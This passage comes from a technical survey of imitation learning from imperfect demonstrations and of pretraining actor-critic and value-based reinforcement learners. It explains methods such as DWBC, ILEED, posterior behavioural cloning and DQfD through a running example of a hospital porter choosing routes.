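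Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Fumihiro Sasaki and Ryota Yamashina that favours the most common actions in the data. It first clones all of the data, then repeats the training with each action weighted by the probability the previous clone gave it. If the porter takes the tunnel on 80% of trips, the first reweighting raises the tunnel's share to $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or 94%, and the second to 98%. If the porter takes the tunnel on 40% of trips, the share falls to 31% and then to 23%. Xu and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs most of the data to be good.

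### Confidence scores

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, ask someone to score part of the data. The confidence score $r(s,a)$ is the probability that a recorded action came from an optimal policy. If a fraction $\alpha$ of all the data is optimal, Bayes' rule gives the distribution the learner should imitate:

$$p_{\text{opt}}(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)\,p(s,a)}{\alpha}.$$

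Suppose a skilled porter makes a third of all trips and always takes the tunnel, while the other porters take it on a quarter of theirs. Half of all trips then use the tunnel. A tunnel trip has a confidence of $2/3$ and a courtyard trip has a confidence of zero. After reweighting, the tunnel's share is $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12 \div \tfrac13 = 1$, so the learner always takes it.

Wu and colleagues developed two versions. In 2IWIL, a classifier learns from the scored recordings and predicts scores for the rest, and GAIL then trains on the weighted data. IC-GAIL has no separate prediction step. It mixes the learner's behaviour with the non-optimal part of the data and trains the learner until the mixture looks like the whole dataset, so the learner has to supply the missing optimal behaviour.

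"Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration" tested two variants of GAIL, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, on MuJoCo tasks. The data came in equal amounts from an optimal policy and two partly trained ones, and 20% of it had confidence scores. Both variants clearly outperformed ordinary GAIL, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy in four tasks. Adding unscored data improved performance. The improvement was smaller for Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, possibly because the scores did not contain enough information.

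The paper suggests that basketball fans could score play they could not produce themselves, but in the experiments the scores came from a classifier trained beforehand on the demonstrations. Both methods still worked on the Ant task after the experimenters added random noise to the scores. This test does not cover the errors of people who share a misconception, which would be in the same direction rather than random.

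Sometimes the confidence scores come directly from the reward. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) compared its method with 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, which need confidence scores, on data that had none, so it used the demonstrators' normalised rewards instead. This gave 2IWIL and IC-GAIL reward labels for part of their data.

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) learns confidence scores for the demonstrations instead of requiring them as input. The method trains a policy on weighted demonstrations, evaluates it with a second loss, and adjusts the weights to improve the result. The second loss has to supply the information about quality. The paper's stated limitations include the need for demonstrations that contain useful behaviour and for a learner that moves in the same way as the demonstrator.

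### A small clean set

Other methods start with a few recordings known to be good and a larger set of mixed quality. Kim, Seo and colleagues explain in *DemoDICE* (2022) that the good recordings cover only a small part of the states and actions, so learning from them alone is unstable. The larger set can improve coverage if the learner can find the useful parts.

Xu and colleagues use a discriminator for this purpose in their method, DWBC (discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning). Training it simply to separate the two sets would not work, because a flexible network could learn to output 1 for every clean recording and 0 for every mixed one, including the good ones. They therefore use a loss designed for data in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest are unlabelled:

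$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[-\log d] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed}}[-\log(1-d)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[-\log(1-d)].$$

Here $d$ is the discriminator's output and $\eta$ is the assumed share of good data in the mixed set. The third term compensates for the good recordings that the second term treats as bad. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d(s,a) = \eta\,\frac{p_{\text{clean}}(s,a)}{p_{\text{mixed}}(s,a)}.$$

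For the same porters, this gives $\tfrac13 \cdot 1 \div \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$ for the tunnel, which is the confidence score that Wu and colleagues would ask a person to provide. The clean set can therefore replace the scores if the designer has a reasonable estimate of $\eta$.

DWBC also gives the discriminator the current policy's probability for each action. This helps when, for example, the clean set shows only the ends of good trips and the mixed set contains the beginnings of both good and bad ones. The discriminator could not identify the good beginnings from the states alone, but the probabilities may help if the policy has learned something about good actions. The discriminator's output, $d$, sets the weights for cloning. A recording from the mixed set has a weight of $1/(1-d)$, which is 1 when $d$ is zero and 10 when $d$ is 0.9, so bad recordings still count, but less than good ones.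 The clean recordings have a separate term in the loss. Xu and colleagues report higher returns and faster training than with the other methods they tested.

DemoDICE uses the same two kinds of data but looks for a good distribution over states and actions that stays close to the data. Its main technical contribution is to replace GAIL's adversarial training of two networks with a single convex optimisation, which Kim, Seo and colleagues found much more stable. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* argues that this constraint is too restrictive when most of the data is very poor, and proposes a looser one.

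### Problems with resemblance to the clean set

Later work has found weaknesses in these methods. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) notes that discriminators overfit easily. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) notes that they also become biased when the clean set is much smaller than the mixed one, which is usual because mixed data is easier to collect. To counter this bias, the paper adds a regularisation term to the discriminator's loss.

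A more basic problem is that a recording can be useful without resembling the clean set. Suppose the clean trips never leave the path, but one recording in the mixed set shows a porter steering a cart back from the edge of the lawn. A discriminator would give that recording a low weight, even though it contains the correction that a cart trained by behaviour cloning most needs. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) makes this objection to methods that select behaviour by its similarity to a few good demonstrations.

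*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) proposes weighting actions by their estimated advantage over the learner's current policy. A mediocre action then counts as useful if it is better than what the learner would currently do, even if no skilled demonstrator would choose it. But advantage is difficult to estimate without rewards, and the information about quality still has to come from the clean set.

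*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adds a third set of recordings, which are known to be bad. To include DWBC in its comparisons, it gives that method one discriminator for good behaviour and another for bad, and uses the difference between their outputs. Failure can be easier to identify than excellence, since anyone can see that a cart is stuck on the lawn. But examples of failure would not show whether the tunnel is better than the courtyard, because both routes avoid the lawn.

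### Demonstrator identities

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, need neither scores nor a clean set. Their method, ILEED, needs to know only who made each recording. It assumes that demonstrator $i$ has an expertise level $\rho_i(s)$ between 0 and 1 in each state, and that

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{k},$$

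where $k$ is the number of possible actions. An expertise of 1 means acting optimally, and an expertise of 0 means choosing at random. ILEED finds the policy and the expertise levels that together make the recordings most probable. Expertise depends on the state because one demonstrator may be good at steering and another at choosing routes, and the learner can then combine their strengths.

Suppose one porter takes the tunnel on 90% of trips and another on 60%. If the best policy always takes the tunnel, their expertise levels at the fork are 0.8 and 0.2, and ILEED can recover that policy and score 100 even though both porters make mistakes. If they take the tunnel on only 10% and 40% of trips, the calculation gives the same two levels, but with the courtyard as the best route. If one takes the tunnel on 90% of trips and the other on 10%, no single policy fits both under the model, though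 their behaviour elsewhere might show which porter is more skilled.

Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can recover the optimal policy if the demonstrators' mistakes follow the model and certain conditions on the states hold. They tested it on simulated grid worlds and on recordings of people controlling robots and playing chess endgames. It outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%.

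| Method | Information in place of the reward | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| T-REX | A ranking of the demonstrations | The learned reward still holds for better behaviour |
| D-REX | None from outside | Noise makes the clone worse |
| Sasaki and Yamashina's cloning | None from outside | Good data is in the majority |
| 2IWIL and IC-GAIL | Confidence scores for part of the data | The scorer recognises optimal behaviour |
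| DWBC and DemoDICE | A small clean set | Useful behaviour resembles the clean set |
| ILEED | Demonstrator identities | Mistakes are random |

### Artificial mistakes and real ones

Experimenters usually make flawed demonstrations by stopping a program's training early or by adding noise to a good policy. Neither method produces demonstrations that closely resemble those of a person who has done a job for years and still does part of it wrongly.

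A partly trained program makes mistakes that more practice would remove, so its recordings tend to improve along a single path towards the optimal policy. This suits methods that learn from rankings, and T-REX's success with demonstrations ordered by age depends on it. However, a porter with a false belief about the tunnel may become faster and smoother every month without changing routes, and a reward learned from that progress would favour a fast trip through the courtyard.

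ILEED models mistakes as random slips. Added noise produces similar mistakes, so noisy demonstrations test the method under favourable conditions. Wu and colleagues motivate their work with human lapses, such as limited attention and the about 14 turnovers in a professional basketball game. Attention tends to fail for several steps at a time and in particular situations, and independent noise at each step does not reproduce this pattern.

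The choice of artificial mistakes can also change which method looks best. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) tested DemoDICE and DWBC with two kinds of additional data, from a noisy version of a good policy and from the full training history of a program. Each method did well with only one kind. A simpler method, which weights each recording by an estimate of how much more common it is in the clean data than in the combined data, did well with both. Results from either kind of synthetic data may therefore not predict how the methods would rank on recordings of people.

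The T-REX experiments used both kinds of demonstrator in Q\*bert and Space Invaders, which allows a small direct comparison. In Space Invaders, T-REX scored 1,092 with demonstrations from novices and 1,033 with those from partly trained programs, so human mistakes did not hurt it there. The Q\*bert scores differ widely, but they depend heavily on whether the policy finds the trick with Coily. T-REX failed on maze games with both programs (Hero) and people (Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman), which suggests that the type of game mattered more than who made the mistakes.

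## Experiments in pretraining policy-based methods

The simplest way to use reward-free demonstrations for pretraining is to clone the demonstrator, then train the clone with rewards using a policy-based method, which adjusts an explicit policy. The experiments mostly measure how much this reduces the practice needed, and some show the learner losing what it copied.

### Cloning as a warm start in AlphaGo

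In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used behaviour cloning to begin training the first version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. They trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. It was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network. They then copied its weights into a second network, which played against earlier versions of itself and received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second network beat the first in more than 80% of games. Without searching ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, compared with 11% for the best earlier network trained only by imitation.

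The human games were less useful for training a value network, which predicts the winner from a position. A network trained on them memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues therefore trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy played against itself. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones.

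The finished program searches through possible continuations and uses a policy network to suggest moves. It performed better with the clone in this role than with the stronger network, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. A policy's own score therefore only partly indicates how useful it will be as a starting point.

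### The drop when practice begins

AlphaGo's policy learned directly from game results. Most later work uses actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values, which are used to identify actions that are better than the actor's average. Behaviour cloning trains only the actor, so reinforcement learning starts with a randomly initialised critic.

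Suppose the cloned cart takes the tunnel on five trips in twelve, and the untrained critic happens to value the tunnel at 20 and the courtyard at 50. The actor then shifts towards the courtyard, and it may have largely unlearned the tunnel by the time the critic has trained on enough trips to correct its estimates.

*PIRLNav* (2023), on robots that search a building for an object, reports that fine-tuning a cloned policy with a randomly initialised critic "leads to a rapid drop in performance". Training the critic on the human demonstrations would not have helped, because they contained only successes and would have led it to overestimate returns. The method instead freezes the cloned policy, lets it act, and trains the critic on the results. It then gradually raises the policy's learning rate from zero while lowering the critic's.

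*Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) found a drop in performance mainly where the pretrained policy was weak, followed by a quick recovery. Adding a behaviour cloning term to the actor's loss or updating the critic more often reduced the drop. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied learners that add corrections to a fixed policy, and found that data from that policy's rollouts quickly reduced the critic's errors.

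Training the critic first does not always work. *Policy Decorator* (2024) tried it with soft actor-critic, a method that also rewards the policy for acting randomly and adjusts the weight of that reward automatically. The weight and the critic's loss both exploded. Fixing the weight during the warm-up merely delayed the problem in three of six runs, and ordinary fine-tuning worked better.

### Training the critic on demonstrations without rewards

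Zhang and Ma found a way to use reward-free demonstrations for the critic as well as the actor. They start from the performance-difference identity, which they take from earlier work:

$$J(\pi_D) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The right-hand side evaluates the learner's advantages at the demonstrator's states and actions. To prove the identity, we write each advantage as the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$. When we add these up with their discounts, every value except the first cancels, which leaves the demonstrator's total reward minus the learner's value at the start, or $J(\pi_D) - J(\pi)$.

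The cloned cart scores 65, so its advantages at the fork are +35 for the tunnel and −25 for the courtyard. The porter takes each route half the time, so the average advantage of the porter's choices is $\tfrac12\cdot 35 - \tfrac12\cdot 25 = 5$, which equals the difference between the porter's score of 70 and the clone's 65.

Because Zhang and Ma assume that the demonstrator is currently at least as good as the learner, the right-hand side of the identity cannot be negative. The learner doesn't know its true advantages, but it can estimate them from its critic $Q_w$:

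$$\hat A(s,a) = Q_w(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)\,Q_w(s,a'), \qquad M = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \hat A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A negative $M$ means that the critic rates the demonstrator below the learner. This rating must be wrong under the assumption, so the critic needs correcting.

The constraint $M \ge 0$ applies to the demonstrations as a whole, so it allows individual mistakes. A porter who steers well but chooses the wrong route can still do better than a novice cart that keeps driving onto the lawn. The constraint is also weak, because a critic that gives every action the same value satisfies it with $M = 0$. Zhang and Ma therefore add their demonstration terms to the algorithm's ordinary updates, which use rewards from practice.

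### The sign of the critic's loss

According to Zhang and Ma, the critic is accurate enough if it satisfies the constraint and needs an update only if $M$ is negative. The loss to minimise should therefore be $[-M]_+$, where $[x]_+ = \max(0,x)$. The formula in the 2018 paper instead contains $[M]_+$, which is zero when the critic violates the constraint and grows with $M$ when the critic satisfies it.

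The paper says that the critic's term is zero in its Atari experiments because the constraint holds, which also conflicts with the printed sign. *Pretrain Soft Q-Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019), which extends the method to soft Q-learning, prints the loss with the minus sign and updates the critic only when it violates the constraint. The 2018 formula is therefore probably a misprint, although the 2018 paper does not settle which sign its experiments used.

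### The demonstrated action drops out of the actor's update

The actor's update follows the gradient of $-M$ with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$, with the critic held fixed. The contribution of one recorded step, apart from its discount, is

$$-\nabla_\theta \hat A(s_t,a_t) = -\nabla_\theta\Big[Q_w(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'\mid s_t)\,Q_w(s_t,a')\Big] = \sum_{a'} Q_w(s_t,a')\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a'\mid s_t).$$

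The demonstrated action $a_t$ appears only in the first term inside the brackets, which does not depend on $\theta$ and so drops out of the gradient. The rest is an ordinary policy update in a state that the demonstrator visited. The gradient in Zhang, Li and colleagues' paper likewise averages over the policy's own actions. A demonstrated action can therefore influence the actor only by changing the critic.

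The update is also approximate when a trip involves several decisions. The formula holds the value of the demonstrated action fixed, but the true value depends on what happens later in the trip, which changes with the policy.

### One critic update with two actions

Take the porter who uses the tunnel on 80% of trips, and a learner that chooses between the routes at random. The critic values the tunnel at 40 and the courtyard at 60, so its average is 50 and its estimated advantages are −10 and +10. The porter's choices give

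$$M = 0.8\cdot(-10) + 0.2\cdot 10 = -6,$$

which violates the constraint. The gradient of $M$ with respect to each action's value is the porter's probability of that action minus the learner's, or $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ for the tunnel and −0.3 for the courtyard. A step of size 10 changes the two values to 43 and 57 and raises $M$ to −4.2. After three more steps, the values are 52 and 48. $M$ is then 1.2, and the corrections stop.

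Before the first correction, the actor's update makes the tunnel less likely, even for recordings in which the porter took it, because the critic gives the courtyard a higher value. After the fourth correction, the same update makes the tunnel more likely. Behaviour cloning would have made the tunnel more likely from the start.

The corrections favour whatever the demonstrator does more often than the learner. A porter who always takes the courtyard would push the critic towards the courtyard whenever $M$ was negative, and only the rewards from practice could correct that.

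### Results with DDPG and ACER

Zhang and Ma tested their method with two actor-critic algorithms, using demonstrators trained by the same algorithms. They used DDPG, which handles continuous actions, to control three simulated robots in MuJoCo, with 60,000 simulation steps of pretraining. On HalfCheetah, performance rose quickly, fell when pretraining stopped, and then improved faster than without pretraining. The results on Hopper and Walker2d were unstable, though the smoothed curves also rose faster with pretraining.

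ACER, which handles discrete actions here, played five Atari games. Pretraining helped in all five, and performance did not fall when it ended. Zhang and Ma explain this by saying that a random policy and a random critic always satisfy the constraint, so the critic's term is always zero. This is doubtful, because a random critic can easily rate the demonstrated actions below average. If it were true, the demonstrated actions would have taught the learner nothing, since they also drop out of the actor's update. The benefit would have come from updating the policy in the states the demonstrator visited. (ACER's actor and critic share most of their layers, so the actions could still have had an effect if the gradient passed through those layers.)

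The experiments compare the method only with the same algorithm without pretraining, so they do not show whether it is better than cloning the actor. The paper gives learning curves but no table of scores. The method also requires a critic that estimates the value of each action. Zhang and Ma note that this excludes algorithms whose critic estimates only the value of each state, such as the widely used PPO.

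### Training the critic on the clone's own trips

Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, pretrain both of PPO's networks. They first train the actor by behaviour cloning on the demonstrations. They then run this actor in the environment, where rewards are available, and train the critic to predict the return that followed each state. PPO then continues training from both networks.

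The critic must be trained on the clone's returns because they may differ from the demonstrator's. A critic trained on the porter's trips would predict 70 points at the fork, while the clone averages 65. The clone's choices would then seem 5 points worse than predicted on average, even though the clone was performing as usual.

Kernbach and colleagues add two refinements. They let the clone's episodes run longer, because simulators often cut episodes off at a fixed time, which makes states near the end look less valuable than they are. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, about 690 extra steps keep the error below 0.1. They also freeze most of the actor after cloning and train only its last part, which receives both the original observation and the frozen part's output. The longer episodes reduced the number of steps needed by 10.4%, and the partly frozen actor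 reduced it by 22.1%.

The experiments covered 15 simulated robot tasks. The demonstrators were programs whose training stopped at 65% of a target return, and the learner had to reach the full target within a million PPO steps. The table gives the total steps, in thousands, for eight of the tasks, including steps used for the demonstrations and the clone's trips. A dash means PPO never reached the target.

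| Task | No pretraining | Actor only | *PIRLNav* method | Actor and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 588.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 30.9 |
| Walker2d | – | 190.6 | 68.6 | 56.1 |
| Ant | 544.0 | 191.0 | 157.0 | 98.7 |
| Reacher | 272.0 | 196.8 | 36.8 | 58.7 |
| FetchPickAndPlace | – | 210.0 | 90.0 | 106.0 |
| Humanoid | – | 52.1 | 88.1 | 53.1 |
| HumanoidStandup | 405.0 | 66.0 | 91.0 | 68.6 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 115.0 | 10.9 | 12.4 | 11.9 |

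On the six tasks where PPO reached the target without pretraining, pretraining both the actor and the critic saved an average of 86.1% of the steps. Cloning the actor alone saved 69.0% on these tasks, so most of the benefit came from the clone. Across all 15 tasks, adding the critic saved an average of 30.9% compared with pretraining the actor alone, and the full method saved 20.5% compared with the method in *PIRLNav*.

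Critic pretraining did not help on the last three tasks in the table. PPO needed exactly as many fine-tuning steps with the pretrained critic as without it, and pretraining required additional trips by the clone. Kernbach and colleagues note that the two Humanoid tasks have far more input variables than the others, but they do not know why the critic failed to help.

When only the actor was pretrained, performance on Ant and Walker2d fell below the demonstrator's level during the first 200,000 steps of practice. Pretraining the critic reduced such drops in some tasks but not all.

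The totals leave out the training that produced the demonstrators and the search for good settings, such as the number of trips for the clone. Leaving out the demonstrators' training would matter less if they were human. These demonstrators were programs whose training had stopped early, so their performance gap was also of a kind that more training closes easily.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) uses a similar method to initialise a Q-network, giving every action in a state the same value, estimated from the cloned policy's episodes. Failed episodes are also useful because they show which states lead to low returns.

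### Actions that a clone never tries

A good critic can't help a policy learn actions that the policy never tries. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong et al., 2025) shows that a behaviour-cloned policy can perform as well as possible before reinforcement learning and still be impossible to improve.

They analyse a tabular clone, which simply copies the recorded frequencies. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the demonstrator took action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s)$ the number of visits to $s$, the clone takes the action with probability $N(s,a)/N(s)$. It acts at random in states without recordings. With $S$ states, $n$ recordings and rewards between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, a 2020 result bounds its average shortfall by

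$$J(\pi_D) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \;\lesssim\; \frac{H^2 S \log n}{n}.$$

No method that learns from the same recordings without rewards can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. The cloned policy is therefore hard to beat if only its own performance matters.

For fine-tuning, Wagenmaker and colleagues also ask for demonstrator action coverage. A policy has coverage $\kappa$ if

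$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\ge\; \kappa\,\pi_D(a \mid s)$$

for every state, step and action. A learner with coverage of 0.1 may need ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try a particular action. With coverage of zero, it may never try it.

The counterexample has one decision and three actions. In a hospital version, a porter takes the courtyard on 96% of trips and each of two service lifts on 2%. One lift leads to the laboratory and earns 1 point, while the other two routes earn nothing. The porter averages 0.02 points per trip, and the best policy earns 1.

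There is a 61% chance that none of the twelve recordings shows the demonstrator taking either lift. If so, the clone always takes the courtyard, so it receives no reward and learns nothing about the lifts, however long it practises. Even a guess between the lifts would be wrong half the time. The demonstrator is very poor, but it occasionally makes choices that the learner needs in order to improve, and the clone never makes them.

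Making the clone occasionally act at random would restore coverage but worsen its performance in every state. For example, a cart that has learned to follow a narrow path would sometimes swerve onto the lawn. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, in some environments, the clone keeps its performance guarantee only if the share of random actions shrinks at least roughly as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recordings. With more recordings, the learner may therefore take longer to find a rare action this way.

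### Sampling from the posterior

Their solution is to act more randomly only where the recordings leave doubt about what the demonstrator does. Before seeing any data, the learner treats every possible demonstrator policy as equally likely. The recordings turn this prior into a posterior distribution. With $k$ possible actions, the average policy under the posterior is

$$\hat\pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+k}.$$

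After twelve courtyard trips, each unseen lift has a probability of $1/15$, or 6.7%. After 1,200 recordings without a lift, each lift would have a probability of $1/1203$. The learner therefore experiments more at a fork with few recordings and stays closer to the demonstrator's behaviour where there are many.

The method in the proof mixes the posterior policy with the clone, giving the posterior policy a weight of at most $1/H$. If the trip has 50 steps, the learner tries each lift about once in 750 trips (ignoring a small correction in the full method). This is slow, but the plain clone would never try either lift. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture keeps the clone's performance guarantee up to a constant and has coverage of about $1/(k+H)$ for rare actions, ignoring logarithms. No method that keeps the guarantee can do better than about $1/k$ in the worst case, so the result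 is close to the best possible when the horizon $H$ is no larger than the number of actions $k$. In long tasks with few actions, a gap remains between the two bounds.

Robots have continuous actions, so the practical version cannot count them. Instead, it trains a group of networks to predict the demonstrator's action, each on a different random resample of the recordings. More disagreement between the networks indicates that the recordings leave more doubt about the action. The method adds noise to the recorded actions in proportion to this disagreement, then trains the final policy on the altered recordings by ordinary behaviour cloning, so pretraining requires no rewards. The policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action and can represent several ways of acting in the same state.

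### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

Wagenmaker and colleagues used human demonstrations from two collections of simulated manipulation tasks, Robomimic and Libero. In one set of experiments, the pretrained policy ran for up to 2,000 practice episodes with a reward only for success, and a critic learned from these episodes. At test time, the policy sampled several actions at each step and the critic selected the best, a method called best-of-N sampling. The table gives success rates in percent after 2,000 episodes.

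| Tasks | Cloning | Cloning with equal noise everywhere | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Lift | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Robomimic Can | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |
| Libero, 16 kitchen tasks | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

On Libero, the three policies had similar success rates before fine-tuning (22.2%, 20.9% and 23.5%). Posterior cloning gave its largest gain there, with 25 recordings per task, and only a small gain on Can and Square, with 300. This fits the theory, since more recordings leave less uncertainty about the demonstrator's behaviour. With a different fine-tuning method on Square, plain cloning matched posterior cloning once it had 50 recordings.

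Posterior cloning also helped DPPO, a policy-gradient method that adapts PPO to diffusion policies. On Square, DPPO needed about half as much practice to reach 75% success when it started from a posterior clone instead of an ordinary one.

For the tests on a real robot arm, people recorded ten demonstrations of putting a toy ear of corn in a pot. The robot then practised this task and a second one, picking up a banana, for 100 episodes each.

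| Task | Cloning, before practice | Posterior cloning, before practice | Cloning, after practice | Posterior cloning, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put corn in pot | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Pick up banana | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

With so few trials, chance could explain the difference on the banana task after practice, but it is less likely to explain the difference on the corn task. The experimenters also tried several settings for each method and reported the best.

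A further experiment suggests that the benefit comes more from giving the critic good actions to choose from than from trying more actions during practice. The proof, by contrast, concerns actions that never appear in practice. On Lift, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one policy to collect the practice data and another to propose actions at test time. The success rate was 68.1% when the ordinary clone did both, and 82.7% when the clone collected the data but posterior cloning proposed the actions. When posterior cloning collected the data and the clone proposed the actions, the rate was only 29.4%. AlphaGo's search similarly benefited from the varied moves its clone suggested.

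The guarantee covers only actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes. If a porter believes the tunnel floods and never uses it in the rain, the learner has no reason to try it on wet days. Posterior cloning may still try the tunnel while recordings are scarce, but this becomes less likely with every recorded trip through the courtyard in the rain. Coverage also does not ensure efficient practice, and Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open what would ensure it.

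### Which clones are easy to improve

Sun and Song (2026), in *From Prior to Pro*, looked for measurable properties that make a clone easier to fine-tune. Their method, DICE-RL, freezes the clone and trains a small network to correct its actions. Starting from 50 demonstrations, it raised the success rate on Tool Hang, a precise simulated assembly task, from 45% to over 90% in about 2,000 practice episodes.

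They sampled many actions from each clone and used a critic to separate good ones from bad. The results depended most on how often the clone proposed a good action and how varied its bad actions were. Varied bad actions are harder to fix because each correction applies to fewer of them.

The two quantities can rank policies differently. On Transport, another simulated task, a clone of demonstrators with mixed skill proposed good actions more often than a clone of proficient demonstrators, and performed better before fine-tuning. But its failures were more varied and it performed worse after fine-tuning, so variety is not valuable in itself. Posterior cloning adds variety selectively, in states where the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain, but some of the added actions will still be bad.

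As cloning continued, the bad actions became less varied, but the clone also produced good actions less often. The best starting points for fine-tuning came from the middle of pretraining, so the clone with the lowest loss may not be the best choice. On Transport, increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 to 150 sped up learning and raised peak performance.

These measurements are hard to use for choosing a clone in advance because they depend on a critic, which needs rewards from practice. The comparison of demonstrator skill also comes from only a few tasks. A designer whose demonstrations lack rewards could still save clones from several stages of training and test each with a short period of practice.

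## Experiments in pretraining value-based methods

A value-based method learns Q-values and usually takes the action with the highest one, so it has no separate policy to train by behaviour cloning. A recorded action shows what the demonstrator chose, but not the value of that action or its alternatives.

### Many Q tables for one policy

Suppose the porter always takes the tunnel. All three of these Q tables make the cart do the same.

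| Q table | Tunnel | Courtyard |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 100 | 40 |
| Too low | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Too high | 500 | 450 |

The tables fit the recordings equally well, but the carts behave differently once they practise with rewards. Suppose each trip moves the chosen route's value a tenth of the way towards the return. In the third table, two trips through the tunnel lower its value from 500 to 460 and then to 424. The courtyard's value is 450, so the cart goes through the courtyard on the third trip. It leaves the better route because the tunnel earned less than its value in the table.

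Such errors also spread to earlier states. Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the temporal-difference (TD) target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Without discounting, the step before the fork should have a value of 100, but the second table gives it a target of 0.3 and the third a target of 500.

Rewards in the recordings only partly solve this. If the porter never takes the courtyard, the recordings can't correct its random initial value, and the maximum in the target can copy that value into earlier states. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, found that ordinary Q-learning failed completely when they trained it on demonstrations alone, even with rewards included.

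### Cross-entropy on Q-values

An early answer was to treat Q-values as the scores of a classifier. In a 2016 workshop paper, Aravind Lakshminarayanan, Sherjil Ozair and Yoshua Bengio added a cross-entropy loss to DQN, the deep Q-network that had learned to play Atari games from screen images. For a recorded action $a_D$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{Q(s,a_D)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}.$$

This is the behaviour cloning loss, with Q-values in place of a policy network's outputs. It depends only on the differences between values, so it is the same for values of 100 and 40 as for 500 and 440. If the porter always takes the tunnel, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, from 0.31 for a difference of 1 to 0.007 for 5 and 0.00005 for 10. The size of the difference therefore depends on how long training continues, not on the rewards.

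Gao and colleagues tested the simplest version of this pretraining in a racing game. They trained a classifier to imitate the demonstrator, used its scores as initial Q-values and continued training with Q-learning. The simulated car drove well after behaviour cloning, but its performance dropped sharply when Q-learning began.

### The margin loss in DQfD

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Demonstrations for Real World Reinforcement Learning*, limit the difference with a margin. Their method, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), uses the loss

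$$J_E = \max_a \big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_D,a)\big] - Q(s,a_D),$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for the recorded action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss is zero once the recorded action's value is at least 0.8 above all the others. During pretraining, DQfD combines this loss with the TD loss and a penalty on large network weights. It then practises with rewards, but keeps the demonstrations in a separate memory and continues to apply the margin loss to them.

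The margin loss is zero only when the recorded action's Q-value is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action in the same state. Hester and colleagues scale rewards so that the largest is 1, which would give the tunnel a value of 1 and the courtyard 0.4. The true difference is 0.6, so the loss is 0.2 even when the Q-values and the porter's choice are both correct. If the recorded trip goes through the courtyard, the loss is 1.4, and reducing it pushes the Q-values towards ranking the courtyard above the tunnel.

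If the porter is inconsistent, the margin loss favours the action taken on most trips. For a porter who takes the courtyard on 60% of trips, the average loss is lowest when the courtyard's value is 0.8 above the tunnel's. The loss also doesn't constrain how the remaining actions compare with each other, as *LIFT* (2018) points out. If the porter takes the tunnel, the loss can be zero even when the courtyard and the lawn have equal values.

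### Whether DQfD's demonstrations had rewards

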